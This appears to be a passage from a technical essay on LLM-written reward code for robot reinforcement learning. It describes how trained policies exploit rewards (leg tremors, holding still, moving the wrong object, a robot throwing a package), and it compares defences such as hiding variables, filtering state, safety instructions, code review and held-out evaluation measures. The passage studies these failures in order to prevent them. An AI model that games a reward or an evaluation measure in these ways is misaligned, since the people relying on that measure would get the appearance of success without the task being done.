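In Eureka's human-feedback experiment, the Humanoid robot trained on Eureka's best original reward did what the fitness function measured but not quite what people wanted. A person replaced the automatic feedback with written comments on how the robot should run, and GPT-4 revised the reward in response. Ma and colleagues then showed 20 people unfamiliar with the work two videos in random order, one for each reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, even though it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

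A missing variable is an unlikely explanation, because the original prompt already included joint positions, joint forces and force sensor readings, which GPT-4 could have used to reward a gentler gait. The fault was in what the reward and the fitness function scored highly, and nothing in the search favored keeping a reward for a gentler gait if it made the robot slower.

The study compares only two policies and measures preference, so it doesn't establish how often Eureka produces an unsafe gait. It is also debatable whether the faster robot hacked its reward, since the task was to run as fast as possible. *Video2Reward* (2024) also points out the limits of a task sentence, since a humanoid can excel at "running fast" without running like a human. To address this, it records the positions of points on the robot's body while testing the policy and uses them as feedback for the next reward.

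Newer models haven't solved this problem, since GPT-5 wrote the reward for the robot that threw its package instead of pushing it.

### Showing the model less

One proposal is to leave risky variables out of the description. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that every component added to a shaped reward gives the policy something new to exploit. If the description lists fewer variables, the model will probably write fewer components.

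Suppose that in the leg-waving task the designer hides joint speeds to prevent the tremor, leaving only joint angles. The model might then reward the angle between the leg and its resting position. The table compares this reward with the original and with a third, which takes the difference between the joint's current angle and its angle half a second earlier and divides it by that half second. All three have a weight of 0.2, and the values are calculated averages per step.

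| Behavior | Joint speed | Angle from rest | Change over half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of 0.5 rad at 1 Hz | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Tremor of 0.1 rad at 8 Hz | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Leg held still at 0.5 rad | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Hiding the speed removes the tremor exploit, but the agent then earns most by holding its leg out and never waving it. Under the half-second version, waving earns the most of the three behaviors. A tremor of the same amplitude at another frequency would earn a little, at most about 0.05. This version needs an extra variable, the earlier angle, so the designer has to give the model more information instead of less.

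Hiding variables can also remove safeguards. Without joint speeds, the reward can't require the robot to stop moving after lifting a cube, and without the previous action, it can't penalize jerky movement. The model may also still use a variable that the prompt leaves out, because the name may have appeared in its training data. To prevent this, the designer has to make the variable unavailable when the code runs.

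*Filtering* keeps a variable but changes what the reward is computed from, as the half-second version does. *CriticHack* (2026) tests this idea on a reward model that scores images of a robot, which has the same problem as reward code. The robot sometimes handled the wrong object, and in one stacking task, training made this more common because the reward model gave these attempts high scores. After each attempt, the researchers copied the simulator's state, put every object the instruction didn't name back where it had started, and scored new images of the result. Moving the wrong object could no longer raise the score.

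Three training runs with this filtered reward ended with no wrong-object stacks, and the success rate on that stacking task rose from 19% to 82%. On a drawer task, wrong-object failures fell by 8.3 percentage points compared with the original reward. The researchers also tried a simpler rule that gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved. This rule failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged neighboring drawers and lost their reward.

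The filter worked because it removed only the movement that shouldn't count. The designer had to know which objects the instruction named and have a simulator that could reset the others. A designer could do the same for reward code by passing it a version of the state with irrelevant objects reset, but this wouldn't help with the leg tremor, where the agent exploits the joint it is supposed to move.

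### Safety instructions, code review and separate measures

A designer can also keep the same variables and ask the model to use them more carefully. *DrEureka* adds safety instructions to the task description. For a four-legged robot that must run at 2 metres per second, the instructions call for steady movement with little change between actions, a torso height near 0.34 metres, a level body, and joints that stay within their limits.

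The results include a fairly direct test of these instructions. Eureka's original method and a version of DrEureka both trained the robot without randomizing the simulator's physics, but only the DrEureka version had the safety instructions. On a real five-metre track, Eureka's policy didn't move forward, while DrEureka's averaged 1.21 metres per second. Randomizing the physics as well raised DrEureka's average to 1.66. The rewards came from separate searches, so luck could explain some of the difference between the two methods, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

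GPT-4's final reward for this task also gives little credit for standing still, because it multiplies its five terms: speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. A robot that stands still gets the maximum for the last four but only $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, for speed, so its total is 14% of the maximum. If the code had added the five terms with equal weights, standing still would have earned 83%.

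Claude's humanoid reward also used multiplication, and Je-Gal and colleagues blamed the multiplication for slow learning. But unlike Claude's, DrEureka's reward has no separate bonuses for posture, and most of its terms fall gradually, so a robot 10 centimetres too low still keeps 61% of its reward. The exception is the term for joint limits, which reduces the whole reward to zero if any joint goes too far.

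Safety instructions cover only the bad behavior that the designer thinks of in advance, and the search may still favor rewards that ignore them. DrEureka's fitness function for running measures only speed, so such a reward can win if its policy runs closer to 2 metres per second in simulation. Ma and colleagues considered adding safety terms after the search instead, but argue that someone would have to write those terms by hand and that a badly scaled one could make the robot too cautious to do the task.

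Reviewing the code can catch exploits that nobody mentioned in the prompt. For each term, the reviewer can ask how an agent might raise it without doing the task, then calculate the reward for that behavior. The calculations for the tremor, the shut door and the motionless humanoid need only the printed code and a few assumptions. They can also raise false alarms. The policies for the leg and the door succeeded anyway, so a suspicious term is a reason to test the reward but doesn't prove that training will fail.

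*CriticHack* includes a check that relies less on the reviewer's imagination. It tests whether the initial policy's attempts with the wrong object, collected before any training on the reward, score too highly compared with its other attempts. The same test would work for reward code if someone could label the attempts. It can only find exploits that already appear in the initial policy's attempts, so it would miss a behavior that emerges late in training.

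The last alternative is to judge the policy on a measure that the reward code cannot read. This can reveal an exploit, though it doesn't prevent one. The reward code also must not have access to nearly the same quantity under another name. In Eureka's Humanoid task, the potentials gave the reward access to almost the same number as the fitness function, so any flaw in that number would have affected both. Videos of the policy or a trial on a real robot are more independent, and the real track exposed a failure that did not show up in Eureka's simulation score.

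Even a good separate measure becomes less reliable if the search uses it repeatedly. Picking the best of many rewards by fitness, as Eureka does, favors any reward that trains a policy to exploit a gap in the fitness function. Designers can guard against this by using one measure during the search and saving another, such as the test races in the Gran Turismo experiments, for the final policy.
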